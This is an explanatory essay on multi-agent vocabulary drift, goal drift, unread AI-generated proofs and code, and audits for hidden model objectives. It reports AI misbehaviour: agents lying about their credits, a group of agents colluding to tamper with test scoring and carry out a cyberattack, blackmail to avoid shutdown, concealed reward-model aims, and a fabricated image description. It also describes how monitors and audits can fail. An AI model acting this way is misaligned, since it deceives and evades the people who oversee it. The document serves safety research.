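| the ledger remembers | Mistral | past actions will count against you | about 5,000 |
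| cold read | mixed | a check by someone with no stake in the result | 1,472 |
| name-first | Claude | putting your own name to a claim, and so taking responsibility for it | 1,065 |
| clean null | GPT | a confirmed absence of any signal, which itself counts as evidence | 863 |

Five thousand uses among ten agents over 16 days is about 31 per agent per day. The agents also modeled new phrases on some of the existing ones. For example, agents who spoke of "cold reads" called independent reviewers "cold hands".

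The researchers also estimated the share of messages they could not understand. Within the first days, it approached 55% in the Gemini town and 50% in the GPT town, and passed 40% in the Claude town. It reached 20% for DeepSeek and stayed below 5% for Qwen and Mistral almost throughout. If these estimates are sound, they show drift in the strict sense, because the messages started out readable.

But new phrases may not have been the cause. The most repeated phrase came from the Mistral town, where the researchers could follow nearly everything. A phrase used thousands of times is also easy to learn. One-off metaphors and technical terms that refer to nothing in particular are harder to understand, and more exposure to the group won't explain a sentence that never had a clear meaning.

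The El País headline says that the agents invented a language "to shut humans out", and Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) makes a similar claim. Andrea Baronchelli, who has spent 20 years studying how groups settle on shared words, rejects both parts of this claim, pointing out in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026) that nobody has shown that the agents invented a whole language or deliberately hid anything. It is also unclear how often such phrases would appear again, because Emergence ran each town only once in the second run.

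Human groups coin jargon too. In a 2015 experiment by Baronchelli and Damon Centola, people were paired up and earned a reward if they gave the same name to a picture of a face. When anyone could be paired with anyone else, one name spread to the whole group, although nobody could see what the whole group was doing.

Most of the strange sentences can be decoded, at least roughly. The linguist Tony Thorne asked ChatGPT to put five of them into ordinary English and published the results in *Language and Innovation* (2026). ChatGPT rendered "True Kintsugi begins with accountability, not poetry" as advice to admit fault before making beautiful statements about repair. (Kintsugi is the Japanese craft of mending pottery with gold.) ChatGPT noted that another sentence, about "Article 5", could not be fully understood without knowing what the article said.

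These translations can leave out important information without the reader knowing. A Claude agent had praised "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". ChatGPT took this to mean that three people had reviewed the paper repeatedly. It missed the word "cold", which meant to the other agents that the reviewers were independent, and that independence was the main reason to trust the paper.

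### Why success does not require human meanings

Facebook's researchers ran into a related problem in 2017, when they trained pairs of bots to bargain over a set of items. The training score rewarded good deals but not grammatical English. When both bots learned from each other, their messages turned into repetitive strings that worked in the negotiation but made no sense to people. The researchers changed the training to keep the language humanlike, partly by letting only one bot learn at a time. News stories misreported this as a panicked shutdown of bots that had invented a secret language. In February 2026, similar stories about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, reminded a former Facebook researcher of the 2017 coverage (Kahn, 2026: *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*).

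A small game shows why a score for success can leave the meanings of words undetermined. One agent sees whether a door is open or shut and sends one of two words, "open" or "shut". A second agent sees only the word and has to give the door's state. Both earn a point if the answer is right.

| Sender's code | Receiver's code | Points |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 1 |
| English | reversed | 0 |
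| reversed | English | 0 |
| reversed | reversed | 1 |

Two agents that both use "open" to mean "shut" can coordinate as well as two that use the words as English speakers do. Ten words can be matched one-to-one with ten situations in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways. Any of these lets the agents communicate perfectly if they share it, but only one matches English.

The starting point matters, though. If the sender follows English with probability *p* and the receiver with probability *q*, they succeed with probability

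*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

When *q* is 0.9, a sender who always uses English succeeds 90% of the time, and one who always reverses the words succeeds 10% of the time. Training therefore strengthens whichever code is already ahead. Language models start out with English far ahead, so they are unlikely to swap the meanings of "open" and "shut". A phrase such as "clean null" could take on a new meaning much more easily because it has no settled everyday one, and a limit on message length would favor it over a full explanation.

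Agents that start from English can still drift away from it. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman started with a model trained on ordinary language and rewarded it when a partner picked out the picture it was describing. They distinguished several kinds of drift that can follow, including broken grammar and words that no longer fit what they describe. They got the best results with human partners when the language model proposed several ordinary descriptions and the reward affected only the choice among them.

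Changing the setting is sometimes enough to change what agents' words refer to. In OpenAI's *Learning to communicate*, agents that were supposed to identify landmarks by colour invented words for positions, such as "top-most". After the researchers removed the shared map coordinates that made these words useful, the agents began to refer to colours.

Unlike these experiments, Emergence World did not retrain the models while the towns were running. The phrases spread through messages and notes that the agents later reread. Clearing those notes would presumably have removed the phrases, whereas a meaning learned in training would remain.

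Agents can move much further from English when their task encourages it. *GlossoGen* (2026) put them in a simulated emergency where each knew only part of the situation and messages were strictly limited. When the agents ran on sufficiently capable models and could discuss afterwards what had gone wrong, they developed codes that were not English, with rules for forming new expressions. New agents could learn these codes, including some whose models were too weak to invent one. This is much better evidence of a new language than Emergence World provides, although the researchers had built the conditions that encouraged it. Developers may create the same conditions to save money. *When LLMs Develop Languages* describes agents that design compact notations for reasoning and keep those that give correct answers with less text, whether or not people can read them.

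Agents' behaviour can change over long runs even when their wording stays stable. In *SCARCE* (2026), a study of groups of coding agents, the negotiators' behaviour visibly drifted over four successive runs, but the wording of their private reasoning hardly changed. The share of new vocabulary fell from about 50% to about 12%. These measures compare words and short phrases, so they could miss an old word used in a new sense.

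The pattern of contacts between agents also affects which word a group settles on. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents that scored points for choosing the same word as a partner, using response patterns taken from four older models. Groups of 1,000 simulated GPT-4o agents settled on "she" over "he" in 95% of runs when every agent could meet every other, but on "he" in 71% of runs when each agent had only four contacts. The study also measured how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn an agreed word. In the most unequal network, it typically took 3% of the population if they were the best-connected agents, 16% if they were chosen at random and 35% if they had few contacts. An operator who wanted to keep a group's vocabulary readable could therefore start with the best-connected agents.

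### Keeping to an instruction

An agent can write fluent English and still stop doing what it was asked to do. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents in a simulated stock market would keep to a goal they had been given when pressured towards other goals. Every model drifted to some extent, though the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text, so an agent that had made many similar trades was liable to make another, regardless of its original instruction.

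Newer models do better on the same test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon et al., 2026) found that they mostly kept to their goals even under deliberate pressure. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, and could see its past actions, many of them drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. This matters for groups, where agents often continue work that others began.

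*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo et al., 2026) found that coding agents were more likely to break an instruction if it went against values such as security or privacy. This is still drift from the operator's instruction, even if some people would welcome it, and the operator may have had a good reason that the agent did not know about.

### What gets lost in a summary

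A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for weeks has to rely on notes. It usually writes a summary at the end of each session, and the next session starts from that summary.

Suppose an agent writes, "Use supplier B for now. Its parts are untested above 40°C, so ask the engineer before ordering more than 100." The first summary of this note might read "Chose supplier B, heat test pending", and the next "Supplier B approved". No one has lied, but the notes now present a provisional choice as settled, so an agent that later orders 5,000 parts without asking the engineer is following them correctly.

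Doubts are easy to lose because a summary can make sense without them. Suppose each summary keeps the decision 99% of the time and the doubt 90% of the time. After 20 summaries, the chance that each survives is

decision: 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%
doubt: 0.90²⁰ ≈ 12%

Coined phrases can lose their explanations in the same way. A summary may keep the phrase "passed a cold read" but leave out who did the reading and what they checked.

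In Emergence World, the agents' instructions included compressed summaries of past events and conversations. Agents could search the full record, but an agent would do so only if it suspected that something was missing. Agents could also save core beliefs in what the platform called a "soul", which took priority over everything else they were told. An agent could therefore turn a conclusion from its second day into a permanent rule and still follow it on the fifteenth day, after the reasons for it were gone.

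A fixed form for handing over decisions would help, with separate fields for the reason, any remaining doubts and the event that should reopen the question. Each entry could link to the original conversation. The form makes notes longer, which offsets some of the space saved by summarizing, so it makes most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse.

### When a team is less careful than one agent

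*Aligning AI Teams*, published by Srinivasan and colleagues in November 2026, found that teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting work. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists also observe in people. Agents in teams checked for problems less often, and were more likely to ignore the ones they found or leave them for someone else.

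A little arithmetic shows how five agents can catch fewer problems than one. Suppose an agent working alone checks 90% of the time and always finds the problem when it checks. In a team of five, each agent expects the others to check and does so only 30% of the time. The chance that at least one of them checks is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

Each agent would have to check at least 37% of the time for the team to do as well as the single agent, and an agent that found a problem would still have to act on it.

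Giving the agents a group chat or having them criticise each other's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead did help, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Both arrangements make clear who has to do what, and both take little effort. But they also make the team depend on a single agent, so a safety lead that drifts could leave the whole team unprotected.

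Agents can also cause harm by serving their own users faithfully. In *Worse Together*, also from November 2026, Paliskara and colleagues simulated four settings where users shared resources. The group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. If ten farmers share a well, for example, ten agents might each secure as much water as possible for their own farmer, while a single agent would have reason to ration it. The ten agents could do this without drifting from their instructions, so checking them one at a time would reveal nothing wrong. But if one agent serves everyone, someone must decide how it weighs one user's needs against another's.

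The most serious known case of agents organising themselves happened outside a simulation. Passaro and colleagues report that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with the scoring of a test, which led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Baronchelli's account of the independent investigation, the agents had found a shared message board and used words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "owner" to coordinate. Some recognised that the attack was wrong and outside their task, but joined in because it seemed useful to the group. A person could have read most of the agents' shared words without a glossary. Baronchelli thinks this vocabulary helped the agents organise, but does not think it caused the attack.

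### How to recognise a real loss of oversight

The deception that Akkil and colleagues verified in the first run was also mostly in plain English. In the Claude town, which had no recorded crimes, they compared messages with accounts and confirmed 18 cases where an agent begged for credits by claiming to have none when it had some. Reading the messages alone was unreliable. An AI classifier flagged 28 statements in the mixed town as deceptive, but only 12 proved to be. Some of the false alarms were truthful reports of theft or arson.

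The share of messages that outsiders cannot follow is a weak measure of lost oversight, because newcomers to a hospital ward or a trading floor also miss much of what people say. A better test would be to plant, say, 100 known acts of sabotage in the first days of a run and 100 similar ones two weeks later. If monitors catch 80 of the early ones and 50 of the later ones, oversight has weakened. If giving the monitors a glossary and the earlier messages brings the later figure back to 80, the problem was vocabulary and is easy to fix. If that material does not help them, but a new AI agent given the same material can join the work at once, the group is communicating in a way that people cannot easily learn.

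Evidence of concealment would require agents to become harder to understand mainly when they discussed something forbidden or believed that someone was watching, and to do so across repeated runs. Outsiders could begin to look in the messages from Emergence World for the first pattern, in which agents are harder to understand mainly when discussing forbidden subjects. In September 2026, SmarterArticles reported that Emergence had promised to publish the full record of the agents' actions but had not yet done so.

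## Proofs and software that people accept before understanding them

People cannot tell whether an agent's message contains a mistake if they cannot follow it. A mathematical proof can be just as hard to follow and still be reliable, because a computer can check every step. In 2026, AI models produced such proofs faster than mathematicians could study them. On 6 October alone, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, according to MathHelm (2026), a new site where mathematicians discuss such papers.

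Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is an extreme case. The 3-SAT problem asks whether a set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Computer scientists commonly assumed that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of choices. An internal Claude model found a method whose time grows more slowly than that, with a proof that a computer can check. The paper's web page carries the label "Human understanding: some parts".

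### What a proof checker guarantees

Anthropic's proof is in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. Lean comes with a program that checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms, a definition or an earlier result. The program cannot check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant.

Take the idea that infinitely many pairs of primes are two apart, like 11 and 13. A correct formal version might read:

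*For every number n, there is a prime p such that p is greater than n and p + 2 is prime.*

A small slip gives:

*For every number n, there is a prime p such that, if p is greater than n, then p + 2 is prime.*

The second statement is easy to prove by choosing *p* = 3 for every *n*. If *n* is below 3, the statement holds because 5 is prime. If *n* is 3 or more, then 3 is not greater than *n*, so the statement holds automatically. A checker would rightly accept this proof, and someone who saw only the result might think it settled a famous problem.

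People also have to check what a formal proof assumes. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of a proof about distances between points. The Lean version assumes two earlier theorems, which the researchers compared by hand with the original publications. Anyone who trusts Lean can skip most of the lines, but still has to read the main statement, the definitions behind it and the two assumptions.

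### Three proofs and how people came to understand them

**The Jacobian conjecture** is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. According to the conjecture, if such a map never sends two nearby points to the same place, it never does so with distant points either. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the model Claude Fable. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his social media post.

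The counterexample is easy to check. It sends three different points, including (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2), to the same place. The last of its three formulas is 2*z*₁ − 3*z*₁²*z*₂ − *z*₁³*z*₃, which gives 0 for the first point and 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 for the second. The other two formulas also give matching values for these points, and another short calculation shows that the map keeps nearby points apart. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with another proof checker, Isabelle. They also proved that the entries in their formal calculation were the intended ones, which guards against the kind of slip in the prime example.

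None of this explains why the counterexample works. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, describes it as looking like "a massive miracle". Up to 1,329 unwanted terms have to cancel, but each of the map's three formulas has at most 120 adjustable coefficients. Tao rebuilt the map from a familiar operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The cubic (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which bracket is the linear factor, so three inputs give the same output. If the linear factor's root differs from the quadratic's two roots, a small change cannot swap it with either, so nearby inputs give different outputs. A further step fits the construction into three dimensions. Tao could verify this step by algebra but had no fully satisfactory geometric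 explanation for it.

**The unit distance problem**, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is to find the maximum number of pairs among *n* points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows barely faster than *n*. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing sets of points with at least *n*^(1 + ε) such pairs, where ε is a fixed number above zero.

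Nine mathematicians then wrote a shorter and more general proof and published it with their comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The model had built its construction from several prime numbers, and Will Sawin saw that one was enough. The short proof gives an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin later raised ε to about 0.014, according to *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026). Improving a proof in this way is better evidence of understanding than being able to repeat it.

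Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything about geometry. He answered "a moderated yes", because the proof showed that number theory has more to offer geometry than people suspected but introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, wrote that he lacked the background to assess the argument in detail. Mathematicians have always relied on colleagues in such cases, which works as long as somebody understands each part.

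**The 3SUM problem** asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. A well-known method takes about *n*² steps, and experts widely believed that no method could do much better, largely because many people had tried and failed to find one (Computational Complexity, *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, 2026). In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented a method that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps, based on a proof by an internal Anthropic model. For a million numbers, that saves about 1% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. The result matters because of what it shows about the limits of computation, so a proof that nobody could follow would have lost much of its value.

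Alman and Vassilevska Williams removed unnecessary algebra and cited existing work in place of parts that the model had needlessly invented. They also strengthened the result, for example by removing one method's reliance on random choices. Vassilevska Williams and a student had tried the same approach years earlier with different ingredients, so she was well placed to recognise it.

These were favourable cases because the arguments were fairly short and used tools that some experts already knew. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thought people might have been less willing to check the details if the simplified proof had been a bit longer. There are also too many proofs to check them all this way. Nine expert readers for each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would mean 6,498 readings.

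### Why STOC asks for videos

STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, changed its rules for 2027 because AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee gives three worries:

- Submissions could become too numerous to discuss properly.
- More of them could be mediocre.
- Speakers might be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers.

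The committee limited each author to five submissions, published every submission with its authors' names, and allowed both authors and reviewers to use AI. It also required a 20- to 30-minute video in which a human author explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

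The previous two conferences each received about 800 submissions, and the committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. STOC's public list shows 1,665. At 25 minutes each, the videos would take about 694 hours to watch, or seven hours per person if the committee's 99 members divided them equally. The requirement is therefore manageable, but it is a weak test because an author can rehearse a talk that an AI helped to write, and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. The committee calls the rules experiments and will announce its decisions in February 2027.

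### Code that fewer people read

Most software has no formal statement of what it should do, so companies rely on colleagues to read each other's changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief ordered them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output, measured as accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer per month, had nearly doubled after ten months.

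| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more developers were contributing. For every 100 changes before, there were now 310, and the number with no human reviewer rose from 11 to about 99. People did more reviewing than before, with the number of changes that had a written human comment rising from 39 to about 65, but reviewing grew much more slowly than the code.

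Quality did not visibly suffer, and the share of changes that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. At the level of AI use seen in April 2026, each developer made 1.8 times as many changes as before but only 1.4 times as many reversals. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that reversals miss many defects and are a poor measure of how easy the code will be to maintain. Somebody also has to notice a fault before reversing the change that caused it, which is harder in code that nobody has read. The company gave its staff unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so its gains in output were probably larger than most firms could expect.

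Few studies have measured understanding directly. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI made them worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults, and on average did not make them significantly faster. This is good evidence about learners, but experienced developers working on familiar code may lose less understanding. In a controlled experiment cited by He and colleagues, code written with AI help was no harder for later developers to extend.

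Some staff at the leading AI companies describe losing their understanding of their own work. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and an Anthropic employee who realises on bad days that they have "no idea what I've been up to". These remarks show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

### Intellectual debt

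In *Intellectual Debt* (2019), the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain wrote that people take on "intellectual debt" when they accept answers without trying to find the theories behind them. A later book chapter by Zittrain compares this with medicine. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, and an explanation of how it works followed in 1995. The leaflet for the wakefulness drug modafinil states that its mechanism is unknown.

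Using a drug without knowing how it works can be reasonable. Researchers test it on people like those who will take it, doctors watch for side effects, and a patient can usually stop. These safeguards work less well if harm takes decades to appear, if the drug reaches people unlike those in the trials, or if patients combine it with other drugs. Ten separately tested drugs can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs, which is far too many to test. A theory of how each drug works helps doctors predict which combinations are dangerous.

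Zittrain uses the Boeing 737 Max to show how parts can interact badly. Boeing gave the plane more powerful engines, which tended to push the nose up. To avoid redesigning the aircraft, it added software that pushed the nose down, and expected pilots to cope if a faulty sensor gave the software wrong readings. Two aircraft crashed. Zittrain treats this as technical debt, the problems that hasty fixes cause later, because engineers could explain the individual parts. The case is therefore only indirect evidence about unexplained parts, but such a failure would be even harder to foresee if nobody could explain the parts either.

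The idea of debt fits proofs less well than software. If a checked theorem means what people think it means, it holds in every case it covers, including unusual ones. Mathematicians can combine a hundred such theorems without any risk of a bad interaction. Without an explanation, they mainly lose the ability to build on the ideas the way Sawin did. A computer program has no such guarantee, because its description rarely lists every condition under which it works, and another program may rely on behaviour that nobody intended.

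### Making understanding a condition

Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI companies hold comprehension audits. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research or engineering and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. The team would need to thoroughly understand the design and what the code does, but would not have to explain how a neural network works internally any better than the rest of the field can. If nobody on the team could explain a key part, work on it would stop until somebody could.

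Sampling would catch widespread ignorance but could easily miss a single dangerous case. If staff do not understand 30% of their projects, ten random audits have a 97% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If the figure is 1%, the chance is about 10%. Auditors would therefore do better to focus on the work that could cause the most harm. They could also ask staff to predict what a new change would do, as researchers tested grandmasters on new puzzles, because a prediction is harder to rehearse than an explanation.

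Readable specifications would let people spend their time on whether a specification captures what they want, which an automated checker cannot determine. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. Requiring the output to contain exactly the same items as the input would rule that program out, and the full specification would still fit in one sentence. It is much harder to write a full specification for something such as a program that helps a doctor choose a treatment.

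At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median AI-written change had 66 lines, compared with 41 for other changes. Splitting large changes would make each part easier to review, but it would not reduce the total amount of code or show how the parts interact.

AI can also explain code and proofs to people. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of code reviewers, developers reported that AI review improved quality and speed, and some used it to understand changes. But those who used it did not find it easier to keep up, and developers worried about relying on it too much. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians, warned that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. Her warning also applies to explanations. Tao discussed the Jacobian counterexample with a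 chatbot and used it to confirm some calculations, but he could check its answers himself. A reviewer with hundreds of changes to approve may not have the time or knowledge to do that.

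## Experiments in finding a model's hidden aim

Even developers who understand all of their training code may not know what aim training has given a model. To test whether an audit could uncover such an aim, researchers have deliberately given models hidden aims, then asked people, and later AI agents, to identify those aims.

### A blind audit

The best-known test is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it had learnt that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, would rate highly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the two stages of the training:

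1. The model learned from invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study. The study supposedly found 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

The remaining five biases were a test of whether the model had learned more than 47 separate habits. The model acted on biases it had only read about, so it seems to have had a general aim of pleasing reward models.

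Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim or how it had been trained. Three had access to its internal numbers and training data, and all three found the aim. Their methods included searching the data, prompting the model in unusual ways and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find the aim.

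One failure is weak evidence about how much access helps. The larger limitation is that the researchers planted the aim using documents that stated it explicitly. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later let AI agents search only the data from the first stage, the agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. If an aim arose by accident, the data would probably contain no such documents.

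### Automated auditors

People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that found the same model's aim in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Combining the findings of many parallel attempts raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts would do about as well if someone could always recognise a right answer (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43%). Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the figures may overstate its ability.

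Another agent held hundreds of conversations at once and found seven of ten behaviours planted in other models, but a person had to review the transcripts it produced. A third agent wrote tests for behaviours researchers named, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it.

Researchers can learn little about auditing in general from a single test model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in some models through example conversations and in others through documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An auditing agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was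 right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from a ready-made auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus adjusting the model's internal numbers towards honesty | 22.3% |

The two best methods take the model out of its usual role as an assistant, which may reveal things it has learned to hide in that role. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, but chatting with it rarely exposed this. When the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs. Both methods relied on a second AI to write varied prompts, and without it they did no better than chat.

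Some tools made the agent perform worse. Models adjusted to be more honest often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false admissions.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, to 22.2% for models that had learned it from examples and had the stronger training. In the latter group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

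A model that does not hide its aim is easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless models.

### Turning internal activity into words

*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities a model gives to possible next words before and after training. In a model with the 52 biases, the words that stood out included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that features in one bias) and "AI", which hints at what the biases have in common. The method requires a copy of the model from before training.

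A natural language autoencoder needs no earlier copy. It tries to describe a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences:

1. The model under study reads a text, and researchers record the numbers that one of its layers produces at one token.
2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives these numbers and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A shortened copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers.

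Training rewards both copies for a close match, on the theory that a description must contain real information if the numbers can be recovered from it. The score is

1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error of always guessing the average pattern)

If the errors are 0.15 and 0.50, the score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score does not require the description to be true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, much like the bargaining bots of 2017. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on readable summaries written by another model. To check for a code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary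 meaning of the words. The quality of the writing still declined steadily during training.

Many of the claims in the descriptions are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several nearby tokens are more likely to be true. But these findings come from claims about the text, which readers can check against the passage, and there is no direct way to check claims about what the model suspects or intends.

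Researchers can test such claims indirectly by editing a description of the model's internal activity and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a man who grabbed a carrot, and the description of its activity at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into numbers, and added the difference to the model's internal activity. When they added a large enough multiple of that difference, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, but it would rarely have worked if the description had been unrelated to the model's next line.

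Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to agents auditing a model with the reward-model aim. These agents could find the aim without any training data, while agents with sparse autoencoders could not do so reliably. However, the researchers knew from earlier work which layer to read, and an auditor examining an unfamiliar model would not. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

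The method is also expensive. Describing every token of a 4,000-token answer would take about two million tokens.

### Describing an image that was not there

Anthropic used this method when it assessed Claude Mythos 5. Its *System Card* (June 2026) reports cases where the model's internal state seemed to differ from what it wrote. In one test, a user asked about an image, but the file contained only a placeholder. The model described an image in detail and showed no sign of confusion. Descriptions of its internal activity as it wrote those words repeatedly referred to fabrication.

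There was no image, so the answer was certainly made up. It is less certain whether the model in some sense registered this as it wrote. Anthropic warns that the autoencoder can invent things, and that its output shows only that the model associates a concept with the situation, not that the model is acting on that concept. The repetition here makes the reading more credible. The distinction affects the fix, because a model that mistakes a placeholder for a picture needs better perception, while one that registers that the image is missing and answers anyway needs training in honesty.

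The published cases cannot show how common such mismatches are. During most of the later training, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript, then used the autoencoder, which takes more compute, on those that looked most worrying. It did not train the model on the probes' scores. Doing so could have taught the model to avoid detection, as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning did.

### Teaching a model reasons

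Finding a bad aim is useful mainly if developers can then remove it, or prevent it in the first place. In 2025, Anthropic and others tested models in fictional dilemmas, such as one where an AI can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer over an affair. Several models blackmailed the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over three such tests.

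| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
| Refusing in similar dilemmas and explaining the ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation cut misbehaviour by only about a third. Adding ethical reasoning to the refusals helped far more. Training on conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice worked as well as the largest set of refusals, with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed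 anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

Comparing the two sets of refusals gives the best evidence that reasons matter, because the model refused in every example in both sets. The advice data are harder to interpret because Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. This may have improved the recommendations as well as the reasons. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%.

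Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, reducing blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in its initial training, which includes much science fiction about dangerous machines. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical later training could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different documents about their intended behaviour.

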